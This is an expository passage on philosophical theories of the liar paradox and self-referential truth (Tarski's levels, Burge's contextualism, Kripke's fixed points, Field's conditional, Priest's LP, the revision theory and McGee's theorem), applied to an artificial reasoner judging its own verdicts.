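Making the operator more general can bring the paradoxes back. Grim added variables that range over sentences and let some sentences serve as codes for others, as numbers do in Gödel's method. The diagonal lemma and the knower paradox then reappeared for operators. Walicki had more success with a different way of quantifying over sentences. The system in *The Definability of Truth in a Logic of Sentential Operators* keeps classical logic and has a truth operator that satisfies "A is true exactly when A" without restriction. Whether a statement is paradoxical in this system depends on the facts. Suppose a Cretan says "Everything I say is false". It is false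 if the Cretan has also said something true, but if it is the Cretan's only statement, no consistent assignment of truth values exists.

Predicates can be made as safe as operators. Des Rivières and Levesque did this by restricting the principles of knowledge to regular sentences, and *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* defends a predicate treatment on which the usual modal principles hold without restriction. Montague's theorem is therefore a weaker argument for operators than it first appears. As Grim concludes, the danger comes from how much a system can express, whether it uses predicates or operators.

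### Nixon and Dean

The most damaging objection to fixed levels comes from ordinary conversation. Kripke imagined an exchange about the Watergate scandal between Richard Nixon and John Dean, his former White House counsel. Dean asserts, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false." Nixon asserts, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each man intends his claim to cover the other's.

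Dean's and Nixon's statements can each cover the other only from a higher level, so no assignment of levels lets both do so. Yet a listener can often work out who is right. Suppose something else Dean said about Watergate was true. Then Nixon's statement is false, whether or not Dean's is true. Dean's statement is true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false, and false otherwise.

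Two programs that audit each other's logs would be in the same position, even if their audits were ordinary. A milder difficulty arises when only one party judges the other. Dean would have to choose a level for his statement before knowing the levels of Nixon's. Nixon may have said that another official told the truth in calling Dean a liar, and the level of that remark depends on what the official said and on what Dean had said before. If Dean chooses too low a level, his statement won't apply to some of Nixon's.

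Kripke concluded that the facts should determine a statement's level, and built a theory that allows this by leaving some sentences without a truth value. This gives up the protection from paradox that made levels attractive. Suppose that Jones's only remark about Watergate is "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false". One of Nixon's assertions is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and the rest are evenly split between true and false. If Jones is right, that assertion is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, it is false, so most of Nixon's assertions are false and Jones is right. The wording of Jones's remark gives no sign of the paradox. A designer who fixes levels in advance avoids such paradoxes but also rules out the exchange between Nixon and Dean, where the truth is often easy to find.

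### Levels set by context

Defenders of levels can reply that speakers don't have to choose a level. Tyler Burge proposed in 1979 that context sets the level of the single word "true", just as it sets what "here" and "now" refer to.

Item 61 reads "The reasoner does not accept item 61". The reasoner declines to accept the item, then finds grounds for accepting it. Burge took this kind of reasoning as his model. A contextualist considers both steps sound. The first concerns acceptanceᵢ, where i is the level supplied by the initial context. When the reasoner reflects on the result, it moves to a wider context k, where it can accept the item in the sense of acceptanceₖ, so its two verdicts no longer conflict.

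Context can also help with Nixon and Dean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a contextualist can let the truth predicate at each level apply to many sentences that contain the same predicate. The two statements can then share a level. In Burge's account, listeners settle on a level through the kind of inference the philosopher Paul Grice described, looking for an interpretation that makes the conversation coherent.

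The evidence for the hidden level comes largely from the paradox it is meant to solve. "Here" changes its reference when the speaker walks to another room, but "true" shows no such change in ordinary talk. Contextualists also disagree about what triggers the shift and at which step it happens. Gaifman (1992) questions whether Grice's kind of inference contributes anything to Burge's account, and instead assigns truth values to individual inscriptions. If someone writes "The sentence on line 1 is not true" on line 1 and again on line 2, the first inscription has no truth value and the second is true. For a reasoner with a log, this would mean that the same words can deserve different verdicts in different entries.

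A harder problem is the sentence "This sentence is not true at any level", often called the Super-Liar. If it is not true at any level, it is correct, so by the contextualist's own reasoning it is true at some higher level. If it is true at some level, it is wrong. Burge answered that no sentence in his formal system has this meaning: "Our theory is a theory of 'true', not 'true at a level'." In his view, the subscripts mark the effect of context, and speakers cannot generalise about them. Leonard, in *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, replies that ordinary speakers can produce the same effect without subscripts, for example by writing on a blackboard that the only sentence on it is not true "no matter how you look at it".

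Burge's answer is even less convincing for an artificial reasoner. If its log records a level number beside each verdict, the reasoner can search the log for every level at which it accepted an item. Its designer would have to explain why it may count the levels but may not make a statement about all of them.

### The verdicts at the top

If the ladder has finitely many levels, the reasoner cannot assess the verdicts it makes at the highest one. Suppose the ladder ends with acceptance₃ and rejection₃. If the reasoner wrongly rejects₃ a statement about its earlier verdicts, it has no word for classifying that rejection as a mistake. A fourth level would supply the word, but the reasoner could not assess the verdicts it made at that level.

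With an endless series of levels, each verdict can be judged from the level above, but the reasoner still cannot judge all its verdicts together. Kripke considered the sequence that starts with "Snow is white" and continues with the statement that this is true, the statement that the second statement is true, and so on. Asserting that every statement in the sequence is true requires a level above all the finite ones. In 1975 Kripke found that defining such levels posed substantial technical problems that hardly anyone had studied. Even if these levels are defined, there is always another above them, so "All my verdicts, at every level, are correct" cannot be placed at any level.

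3-Lisp could leave out almost all of its endless levels because they did nothing unusual. A reasoner cannot safely skip levels of assessment, because it might have found an error at the next level up. A reasoner with finite memory has to stop at some level, and its verdicts there stand without review, whether or not a fixed top level is desirable in a system that learns.

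## The view that some verdicts about oneself must be left open

Instead of levels, Kripke used a single word for truth and let some sentences have no truth value. Others had already suggested that paradoxical sentences are neither true nor false. Kripke objected that nearly all of them had offered suggestions rather than theories, because they never described a precisely defined language that contains its own truth predicate and can refer to its own sentences. Kripke's 1975 paper gives a procedure for building one.

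### How verdicts accumulate

The procedure works for a reasoner's verdicts if "accepts" takes the place of "is true" and "rejects" takes the place of "is false". The reasoner starts with every item open. In each round it works out new verdicts from those of the previous round, using these rules:

- It accepts or rejects items that don't mention verdicts according to the facts.
- It accepts "The reasoner accepts item n" if it accepted item n in the previous round, and rejects it if it rejected item n. For "The reasoner rejects item n", it does the reverse.
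- It accepts "not A" if it rejects A, and rejects "not A" if it accepts A.
- It accepts "A or B" if it accepts at least one of the two, even if the other is open. It rejects "A or B" only if it rejects both.
- It accepts a statement about every item of some kind if it accepts all the instances, and rejects it if it rejects at least one.

It leaves everything else open. The last three rules are Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued scheme. Kripke regarded "open" as the absence of a truth value, not as a third one, just as "undefined" is not an extra number in arithmetic.

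Five items show how the rounds work.

| Item | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70: "2 + 2 = 4" | open | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 71: "The reasoner accepts item 70" | open | open | accept | accept | accept |
| 72: "The reasoner accepts item 71, or it accepts item 60" | open | open | open | accept | accept |
| 60: "The reasoner rejects item 60" | open | open | open | open | open |
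| 73: "The reasoner accepts item 73" | open | open | open | open | open |

In round 1 the reasoner can settle only item 70, which is plain arithmetic. This lets it settle item 71 in round 2 and item 72 in round 3. Item 72 mentions the troublesome item 60, but it is an "or" statement, so the reasoner needs to accept only one half. Items 60 and 73 could get a verdict only if they already had one, so they stay open. Round 4 gives the same verdicts as round 3, so the reasoner has reached a fixed point.

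The reasoner never has to take a verdict back, because no rule treats an open item as evidence for anything. Filling in an open part of a sentence can give the sentence a verdict, but it can't reverse one the sentence already had. The reasoner starts with no verdicts, so it can't lose any in round 1. In round 2 it has the same information as in round 1 plus some more, so it keeps all of round 1's verdicts, and the same holds for each later round. Mathematicians call this property monotonicity. It would fail if the reasoner treated "no verdict yet" as "not accepted". The reasoner would then accept item 61, "The reasoner does not accept item 61", in round 1 and have to withdraw that verdict in round 2.

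Since verdicts only accumulate, the process must reach a fixed point. Every round that changes anything settles at least one open item, so a self-contained list of n items needs at most n rounds. An infinite list may need further rounds after all the finite ones. In Kripke's endless sequence, for example, each statement after the first is that the reasoner accepts the previous one. The reasoner accepts each statement at some finite round, but it has not accepted all of them by any finite round. Kripke therefore pools the verdicts from all the finite rounds and continues from there. The reasoner can then accept "The reasoner accepts every statement in the sequence", which in Tarski's hierarchy required a level above all the finite ones.

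No program could carry out the full procedure for a language that includes arithmetic, because the reasoner would have to accept every truth of arithmetic in round 1, and no program can list them all. Kripke's construction shows which verdicts would be consistent for a reasoner that already knew every fact that isn't about verdicts. A real reasoner can only approximate those verdicts.

### Grounded, ungrounded and paradoxical items

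An item is grounded if the reasoner gives it a verdict at the fixed point it reaches from a blank start, and ungrounded otherwise. This fixed point is called the least fixed point, because every other one contains all its verdicts. Grounded items therefore have the same verdict at every fixed point. Philosophers had long used the idea of groundedness informally, and Kripke believed his definition was the first rigorous one.

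An item still has a level, as in Tarski's theory, but its level is now the round in which it first gets its verdict. The facts determine which round this is, so Nixon's and Dean's claims about each other can have levels without anyone assigning them in advance. The facts also determine whether an item is grounded at all, which is why nobody could detect the paradox from the wording of Jones's remark about Nixon.

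The reasoner can reach other fixed points by starting with a guess. Either guess about item 73 stays the same in every later round, but any guess about item 60 changes in the next round. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value at any fixed point, so item 73, whose verdict is arbitrary, is ungrounded but not paradoxical.

*Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) notes that there are infinitely many independent sentences like item 73, and that for any finite number of them, every combination of true, false and neither occurs at some fixed point. With ten such items, the reasoner would be choosing arbitrarily among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, consistent combinations. It can avoid this choice by using the least fixed point, which leaves all ten open.

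The least fixed point also leaves open some items that the reasoner could settle without choosing arbitrarily. For example, the reasoner accepts "The reasoner accepts either this item or its negation" at some fixed points and rejects it at none. Kripke showed that there is a largest fixed point among those whose verdicts never conflict with the verdicts of any other. Čulina's *How to Conquer the Liar* argues that this fixed point, rather than the least, is the right basis for a model of truth. Kripke considered the least fixed point probably the most natural but made no firm recommendation. A reasoner that wants every verdict to rest on facts other than verdicts has a clear reason to prefer the least.

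### What the reasoner cannot say about its open items

After round 4, the reasoner's log shows that it has not accepted item 60, but the reasoner cannot correctly accept the sentence "The reasoner does not accept item 60". To accept it, the reasoner must reject "The reasoner accepts item 60", and it can do that only if it rejects item 60. Under Kripke's rules, "does not accept" always gets the same verdict as "rejects".

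The reasoner therefore cannot report the gap. "The reasoner neither accepts nor rejects item 60" gets the same verdict as "The reasoner both rejects and accepts item 60". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same equivalence for the liar and says that a central problem for this approach is that it cannot state its own solution.

The same problem affects Gaifman's example of one sentence written on two lines. Lines 1 and 2 both read "The sentence on line 1 is not true." What is written on line 2 seems to be right, but on Kripke's theory neither line has a truth value.

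Kripke conceded that liar sentences are not true in the language he built, but that a speaker can say so only at a later stage, after reflecting on how the procedure assigned truth values. Words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" also belong to this later stage. He wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" had not gone away, and he doubted that anyone could build a language able to express everything.

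Kripke also considered closing the gap once the reasoner has reached a fixed point. The reasoner then counts every item it has not accepted as "not accepted" and returns to two-valued logic. It can now correctly assert that it does not accept item 61. But this assertion is item 61, so the reasoner asserts a sentence that its record does not list as accepted. "Accepts" still refers to the record from before the reasoner closed the gap. A word that also covered the new assertions would have to belong to a higher language, so the reasoner would again need the ladder of languages.

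Some philosophers deny that this is a failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames have in effect held that the liar's not being true is a further fact, which a truth predicate doesn't need to express. This reply is weaker for a reasoner that lacks ordinary information. Bolander's robot has no verdict on where the striped block is, and it needs to recognise this before it can ask. If its only word for acceptance followed Kripke's rules, it could not correctly say that it had not accepted "The striped block is on the dotted block". It would need a second word for what its log contains, and that word could produce a new item 60.

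### Field's conditional

Kripke's rules also make everyday reasoning difficult. When "if A, then B" is read as "not A, or B", the sentence "If the reasoner accepts item 60, it accepts item 60" is open, because both halves of the "or" are open. So the reasoner can't accept the general statement "Everything the reasoner accepts, it accepts". *Field's Logic of Truth*, a review of Hartry Field's book *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008), gives a similar example, "Every true sentence is true". It quotes the logician Solomon Feferman as saying that in Kleene's logic "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on".

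Field's remedy, set out in *A revenge-immune solution to the semantic paradoxes* (2003), is a new "if" that cannot be defined from "not" and "or". It makes both "A if and only if A" and "A is true if and only if A" theorems for every sentence A. Field gives the conditionals provisional values, runs Kripke's procedure with those values, uses the results to adjust them, and repeats this through a series of fixed points. Truth remains transparent, meaning that A and "A is true" can replace each other anywhere.

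Curry's paradox limits the inferences that any such "if" can support. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then photograph 17 shows a whale".

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. By transparency, C holds. So if C is true, photograph 17 shows a whale.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together imply that photograph 17 shows a whale.
4. Lines 1 to 3 derive the whale from the truth of C. If a derivation of B from A always justifies "If A, then B", then "If C is true, photograph 17 shows a whale" holds without any supposition.
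5. That sentence is C, so by transparency C is true.
6. Lines 4 and 5 imply that photograph 17 shows a whale.

The principle in line 4 is the deduction theorem. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) presents the resulting dilemma: either truth is not transparent, or the conditional does not satisfy the deduction theorem. The paper adds a conditional that does satisfy it. Field keeps transparency, so a reasoner using Field's logic could derive B from A and still not be entitled to accept "If A, then B".

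The new conditional lets the reasoner describe its open items. Field uses it to define the operator "determinately", which is stronger than plain truth. The reasoner can then accept that item 60 is not determinately true without accepting that it is not true. But "This sentence is not determinately true" raises the problem again, and describing that sentence requires a still stronger operator. Field therefore defines infinitely many such operators, all within one language. Philosophers call it "revenge" when the notion that solved one paradox is used to construct the next.

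Critics can still object that Field's own mathematical model, which assigns each sentence a value of 1, ½ or 0, seems to produce a new liar sentence, "This sentence does not have value 1." The review of Field's book explains that he can resist this objection because he treats "true" as a logical device for making general claims, and uses the model only to show that the device is safe. The sentences with value 1 in the model need not be the ones that are really true. Rossi (2018) disagrees in *Model-theoretic semantics and revenge paradoxes* and argues that revenge arguments of this kind can reveal limits on what a theory can express.

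Field's defence is less useful for verdicts than for truth. A logician can separate a sentence's value in a model from its actual truth, but a reasoner's entry for item 60 is the reasoner's actual verdict on that item, or the actual absence of one. A reasoner that can read the entry has a reason to want a word for what it records.

The logic is also hard to use. Field specifies its rules indirectly, as whatever the construction supports, and according to the review, nobody can write down a complete set of them. To find out whether a rule is valid, one has to look for a version of the construction in which it fails, with no guarantee of success. Field later extended the logic in *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth*, combining two kinds of conditional to handle statements of the form "All As are Bs", which a reasoner would need for "All my verdicts about cats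 are correct".

### Accepting some contradictions

Graham Priest proposes that the reasoner accept both item 60 and its negation. The logic he uses, LP, keeps the principle that every sentence or its negation holds, but drops the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. The nine-line argument about item 60 still reaches its contradiction, but the reasoner can't use it to conclude that photograph 17 shows a whale. *Notes to Liar Paradox* (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the logic to F. G. Asenjo, who published it in 1966, and the name to Priest.

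Kripke's method can be adapted to build such a language. In Kripke's version, a sentence may be neither true nor false, but never both. In the adapted version, every sentence is true or false, and some are both. The reasoner can then state openly that it both accepts and rejects item 60.

People constantly reason by eliminating one half of an "or". A reasoner that accepts "The animal in photograph 17 is a cat or a dog" and "It is not a dog" would normally conclude that the animal is a cat. But suppose the reasoner accepts both item 60 and its negation. Because it accepts item 60, it must also accept "Item 60 holds, or photograph 17 shows a whale". Since it also accepts that item 60 does not hold, the rule would make it conclude that photograph 17 shows a whale. LP therefore doesn't allow the rule in general. The reasoner may use it safely for consistent items, but it must first know which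 items are consistent.

That knowledge is hard to express. In LP a statement and its negation can both hold, so accepting "The reasoner accepts item 17 and does not reject it" doesn't rule out that the reasoner also rejects item 17. Some critics consider this the counterpart of Kripke's problem, since Priest's reasoner can't say that a sentence is free of contradiction, just as Kripke's can't say that a sentence is in the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this is a real difficulty. It also reports an argument that Curry's paradox needs separate treatment. If the conditional in C lets the reasoner infer B from A and "If A, then B", the reasoner can't accept both C and its negation without also accepting the whale.

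### Probabilities that are only ranges

A reasoner can also leave its degrees of belief partly open. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, extends Kripke's procedure to sentences about their own probabilities, such as

π: The probability of π is less than ½.

Such sentences can arise by accident. In one of her examples, a candidate named Smith says he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. Smith will be the next Prime Minister, but he doesn't know it.

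Campbell-Moore runs the rounds in several possible worlds at once. Each world is a way things might be, and the reasoner assigns probabilities to sets of worlds. Suppose there are three equally probable worlds, and at some round the reasoner accepts a sentence in one, rejects it in another and leaves it open in the third. The probability of the sentence will be at least ⅓ and at most ⅔, whatever happens in the third world. The reasoner can therefore accept "The probability is at least 0.3" and reject "The probability is at least 0.7". It leaves "The probability is at least 0.5" open because that depends on the third world.

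These rules are monotonic too, so the process reaches a fixed point. Each grounded sentence receives a single probability. For example, if someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and the reasoner learns that it is not yellow, the reasoner gives "The ball is blue" a probability of exactly ½ and is certain that it does. At the least fixed point, π and the liar remain open in every world, so their probabilities range from 0 to 1. The same holds for "The liar is true or it is not", which an ordinary probability function would give exactly 1.

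Leaving probabilities open helps with introspection. In their usual form, the principles of introspection require two things:

- If a sentence has probability at least r, the reasoner is certain that it does.
- If it does not, the reasoner is certain that it does not.

The two principles are inconsistent with the ordinary laws of probability. If π has probability at least ½, the reasoner is certain of this, so it is certain that π is false, and π has probability 0, which is a contradiction. If π has probability below ½, the reasoner is certain of that, so it is certain that π is true, and π has probability 1, which is also a contradiction.

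Campbell-Moore restates the principles with a truth predicate. In her version, the reasoner is certain of the sentence "A has probability at least r" if that sentence is true, and certain of its negation if the negation is true. She proves that these principles hold at every fixed point, provided the reasoner is certain which probabilities it assigns to sets of worlds.

The two principles differ on π. Its range starts at 0, so once Campbell-Moore closes the gap as Kripke did, it is correct that π does not have probability at least ½. The usual principle would make the reasoner certain of this, which would lead back to the contradiction. The restated principle does not apply, because the truth predicate covers only sentences the reasoner accepted at the fixed point, and this was not one of them. The reasoner therefore avoids the contradiction by remaining uncertain of a correct statement about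 its own probabilities, which is another form of the gap it cannot report.

Campbell-Moore notes that only the second of the two usual principles causes trouble in this setting. She prefers using the truth predicate to dropping that principle, because the predicate gives a systematic way to state both. Her construction does not yet cover conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the ball is blue given that it is not yellow. A reasoner normally uses these to revise its beliefs when it learns something new, and it is not clear that Kleene's rules allow a definition of them.

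## The view that some verdicts never settle

In the revision theory of truth, the reasoner starts with a guess about every item and changes any verdict that its rule overturns, as often as the rule requires. Kripke's reasoner, by contrast, starts with every item open and never takes a verdict back. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the revision theory independently and published it in 1982, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap wrote the standard account in 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* explains that the theory models the liar's reasoning from "true" to "not true" and back again, which most theories of the liar try to block.

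A circular concept is one whose definition uses the concept itself. Gupta and Belnap's central claim is that such a concept has a rule for revising any guess about what falls under it, rather than a fixed list of the things that do.

### The rule and four cases

A hypothesis h marks every item either "accept" or "reject". The revision rule δ turns h into a new hypothesis:

δ(h) accepts an item if the item would be true with h as the reasoner's actual verdicts, and rejects it otherwise.

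Applying the rule repeatedly produces the revision sequence h, δ(h), δ(δ(h)) and so on. Applying it once is the test used to show that item 60 has no fixed point and item 73 has two. Every item has a verdict in every round, so "does not accept" and "rejects" mean the same thing here, and all ordinary rules of logic hold within a round.

In this table the reasoner starts by rejecting everything.

| Item | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
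|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17: "The animal in photograph 17 is a cat" (it is) | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 60: "The reasoner rejects item 60" | reject | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 73: "The reasoner accepts item 73" | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 80: "The reasoner accepts item 81" | reject | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| 81: "The reasoner rejects item 80" | reject | accept | accept | reject | reject |

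Item 17 settles in round 1 from either starting guess, because the photograph determines its verdict. Item 60's verdict alternates forever, while item 73 keeps whatever verdict it started with. Items 80 and 81 cycle through all four combinations of verdicts and return to their starting combination after four rounds, so a different start changes only where the cycle begins.

The reasoner accepts item 60 in one round exactly when it rejected the item in the round before, and it never does both at once. The nine-line derivation reached its contradiction by treating the two verdicts as simultaneous. Gupta and Belnap do endorse "Item 60 is true if and only if it is not true", but they read "if and only if" as it works in a definition, where it links each new verdict to the previous hypothesis. They give up the demand for correct verdicts. The verdict on item 60 is wrong in every round, and the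 rule can only replace it with the other wrong verdict.

### Stable verdicts

An item is stable in a revision sequence if the reasoner's verdict on it never changes after some stage. An item is categorical if it has the same stable verdict in every revision sequence, whatever the starting guess. Item 17 is categorical. Item 73 is stable in every sequence but not categorical, because its verdict depends on the starting guess. Items 60, 80 and 81 are not stable in any sequence.

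Revision can also settle items that Kripke's least fixed point leaves open. Suppose item 82 is "The reasoner accepts item 83 or item 84", item 83 is "The reasoner accepts item 82", and item 84 is "The reasoner rejects item 82". Under any hypothesis, the reasoner either accepts or rejects item 82, so in round 1 it accepts item 83 or item 84. It therefore accepts item 82 in round 2. From round 3 on, it accepts items 82 and 83 and rejects item 84, as most people would conclude by informal reasoning. Kripke's reasoner never reaches a verdict on any of the three items, because it would first need a verdict on one of the others.

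Such cases are fairly common in small puzzles. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of how language models handle circular statements, used 56 circular systems that each have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. In 15 of them, a procedure that started from "unknown" settled nothing, but revision reached the same assignment from every starting guess.

The word "stable" describes a whole sequence, but a reasoner partway through the sequence may use it too. Let item 85 be "The reasoner does not stably accept item 85". If the reasoner stably accepts item 85, it has settled on a falsehood. If it doesn't, item 85 is true and the reasoner has failed to settle on it. The revision theory classifies item 60 without trouble, but a reasoner that adds items that use the theory's own vocabulary to its list faces a new version of the problem, much as Kripke's reasoner does when it tries to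 describe its own gaps.

### A circular definition

Gupta and Belnap treat truth as one case of a general theory of circular definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with this definition of a new predicate G:

Gx =df ∀y(Ryx → Fx) ∨ ∃y(Ryx ∧ Gx)

To give the letters a meaning, let x be a verdict in the reasoner's log, let Ryx mean "y is a complaint about x", let Fx mean "an auditor has confirmed x", and read G as "sound". A verdict is then sound if it meets at least one of two conditions:

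- If there is any complaint about it, an auditor has confirmed it.
- There is a complaint about it, and it is sound.

The definition is circular because its second condition uses the word "sound". The reasoner can still start with any guess about which verdicts are sound and then revise that guess.

A verdict meets the first condition if nobody has complained about it or an auditor has confirmed it, so the reasoner classifies it as sound from round 1. If a verdict has drawn a complaint and no auditor has confirmed it, the first condition fails and the second returns whatever the reasoner guessed, as with item 73. The definition therefore gives categorical answers about most of the log, except for the unconfirmed verdicts under complaint. Changing the end of the second condition to "it is not sound" would make those verdicts alternate like item 60.

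The definition of truth consists of all statements of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Gupta and Belnap hold that the facts about the world, together with the meanings of the other words, completely determine the revision rule for truth. Those facts and meanings do not determine a verdict on item 73. Aladdin Yaqūb, who also regards truth as circular, concludes instead from the same mathematics that the facts alone don't determine what is true, because a sequence cannot begin without a starting guess.

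### Past infinitely many rounds

Some items need infinitely many rounds. In Kripke's endless series, each statement after the first is that the reasoner accepts the previous one. Let E be "The reasoner accepts every statement in the series". If the reasoner starts by rejecting everything, it accepts each statement in the series at some finite round, but it hasn't accepted them all after any finite number of rounds, just as in Kripke's procedure. Kripke's reasoner could leave E open during these rounds, but this reasoner has to reject it.

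The revision theory therefore adds a stage called ω, which comes after all the finite rounds. The rule δ works from the stage immediately before, and ω has none, so ω instead keeps every verdict that settled during the finite rounds. At ω the reasoner accepts every statement in the series and still rejects E. It then applies δ as usual, and at stage ω+1 it accepts E for good. The sequence continues through ω+2, ω+3 and so on to ω×2, another stage without an immediate predecessor, and onward without end. These stage numbers are called ordinals, and stages such as ω and ω×2 are called limit stages.

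Theorists agree that stable verdicts carry over at a limit stage, but they disagree about items such as 60, which have no stable verdict. Herzberger's rule rejects all such items. Gupta's original rule returns each to its starting verdict. Gupta and Belnap later allowed any choice of verdict for these items, and counted an item as categorical only if it settles the same way under every choice.

The choice can decide whether the reasoner finds the right answer. Let item 86 be "The reasoner rejects at least one of items 86 and 87", and let item 87 be "The reasoner rejects both items 86 and 87". The only consistent assignment is to accept item 86 and reject item 87. A reasoner that starts by accepting both will reject both in round 1, accept both in round 2, and keep alternating through all the finite rounds. Herzberger's rule then rejects both at ω, and Gupta's original rule accepts both, so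 under either rule the alternation starts again and never ends. Roy Cook presented items of this kind as a failure of the revision theory. Löwe explains in *Revision Forever!* that Gupta and Belnap had already met a similar example and dealt with it by considering only "fully varied" sequences, which must at some point try every hypothesis that agrees with the stable verdicts. Such a sequence eventually tries the consistent assignment and stays there.

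A limit rule can also create patterns that the items don't justify. Suppose that item 88 is "The reasoner rejects item 88", which has no connection with item 60. Under Herzberger's rule, the reasoner rejects both at every limit stage, so their verdicts alternate together from stage ω on, and the reasoner stably accepts "Items 60 and 88 have the same verdict". Yaqūb considers such results artifacts of the method and proposes making the verdicts at one limit stage depend on those at others.

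Another oddity is that Herzberger's rule rejects both item 60 and its negation at ω, because neither is stable, even though the reasoner accepts exactly one of them in every finite round after the start. Campbell-Moore (2017), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, proposes that a limit stage should preserve more general properties that the earlier rounds brought about, as well as individual verdicts. These could include the property of accepting exactly one of these two items.

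Löwe finds it worrying that a theory of something as central as truth should depend on such details. He suggests that we stop trying to extract a single official list of truths and treat the patterns themselves as the analysis. It is then enough to report that item 60 has no stable verdict, that item 73 has two, and that items 86 and 87 have exactly one stable assignment. This is more informative than calling them all undecided, but a reasoner that must act on its verdicts still has no rule for choosing one.

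### McGee's result

Gupta and Belnap proposed a second way to handle the disorder at limit stages. An item is nearly stable if, after some point, its verdict changes only within a finite number of rounds after each limit stage. One principle is that the reasoner accepts the negation of an item exactly when it rejects the item. Under Herzberger's rule, this principle fails for item 60 at ω but holds again one round later. Near stability, unlike strict stability, therefore preserves the principle for every item.

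A theorem that Vann McGee proved in 1985 shows a drawback of near stability. In the following series, M₀ is "There is an item in this series that the reasoner does not accept", M₁ is "The reasoner accepts M₀", M₂ is "The reasoner accepts M₁", and so on. If the reasoner starts by rejecting them all, the sequence runs as follows.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | ω | ω+1 | ω+2 | ω+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
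| M₀ | reject | accept | accept | accept | … | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| M₁ | reject | reject | accept | accept | … | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| M₂ | reject | reject | reject | accept | … | accept | accept | accept | reject |

At stage ω the reasoner accepts the whole series. This makes M₀ false, so the reasoner rejects M₀ at stage ω+1. That rejection makes M₀ true again and M₁ false. The reasoner then rejects one item at a time, moving down the series. Every item, including M₀, is nearly stably accepted.

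McGee's theorem concerns any theory of acceptance that includes arithmetic and four principles. First, if the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the reasoner accepts that sentence. Under the other three, the reasoner accepts the logical consequences of what it accepts, never accepts both a sentence and its negation, and accepts a general statement about numbers if it accepts every instance of it.

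1. Suppose that M₀ is false. Then the reasoner accepts every item in the series, including M₀.
2. It therefore accepts M₁, M₂ and all the rest, which are the statements that it accepts M₀, that it accepts M₁, and so on.
3. By the fourth principle, it accepts "The reasoner accepts every item in the series". This is the negation of M₀.
4. It accepts both M₀ and its negation, which the third principle forbids. So the theory proves M₀.
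5. By the first principle, the theory also proves that the reasoner accepts M₀, that it accepts M₁, and so on for each item in turn.

The theory thus proves for each item separately that the reasoner accepts it, and also proves that there is an item the reasoner does not accept. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. It need not contain an ordinary contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of the separate statements. But the theorems can't all be true if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, since the unaccepted item would need a position in the series beyond all of these.

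The theorem applies to FS, a set of axioms for truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard presented in 1987. They validated it by a revision process, as *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020) recounts. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) defends FS by arguing that any particular application of it has a model with only the ordinary numbers, which a finite number of revision rounds supplies. A reasoner that uses FS will therefore never prove a false statement of arithmetic, so it can trust each proof about numbers that it completes. But it can't regard the whole theory as a correct description of its own verdicts.

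### Finding the stable verdicts

A program can completely check a finite, self-contained list. With n items there are 2ⁿ possible hypotheses, so some hypothesis must recur within 2ⁿ rounds, and the sequence then repeats. For ten items, the program has 1,024 starting hypotheses to try.

Once the language includes arithmetic, no program can list the stable truths. A program can list a set only if membership in it can be expressed in the form "There is a number with some checkable property", and the sets of stable truths are too complex for that. John Burgess surveyed their complexity, and that of the sets Kripke's method produces, in *The truth is never simple* (1986). Philip Kremer summarises the results as ranging from the levels called Π¹₁ and Σ¹₁ to Π¹₂ and Σ¹₂. A Π¹₂ statement has the form "For every set of numbers there is another set of numbers such that…", followed by a statement of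 arithmetic. Löwe writes that Gupta and Belnap's definitions reach the full complexity of Π¹₂, and that fully varied sequences reach the next level, Π¹₃. Even a reasoner that could look up every truth of arithmetic could not list sets this complex.

Proof systems face the same barrier. Kremer proved in 1993 that Gupta and Belnap's two main systems for circular definitions have no complete set of axioms and rules. Some versions that use only finite revision sequences do have complete proof systems. A real reasoner could use one of these, but it would lose statements such as E, which need the later stages.

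### Probability as frequency

An item that the reasoner accepts for long stretches between single rejections is as unstable as item 60, but the reasoner accepts it much more often. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) assign each item a probability based on how often the reasoner accepts it along the sequence. In the simplest case, they divide the number of acceptances in the first n rounds by n and take the value that the fraction approaches as n grows. Item 60 gets ½, as do items 80 and 81, which the reasoner accepts in two rounds out of every four. An item with the repeating pattern accept, accept, reject gets ⅔. Item 73 gets 1 or 0, depending on the starting guess.

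The idea comes from Leitgeb (2008). *On the Probabilistic Convention T* requires that a sentence always have the same probability as the statement that it is true. The liar is the negation of the statement that the liar is true, so this requirement alone gives it a probability of ½.

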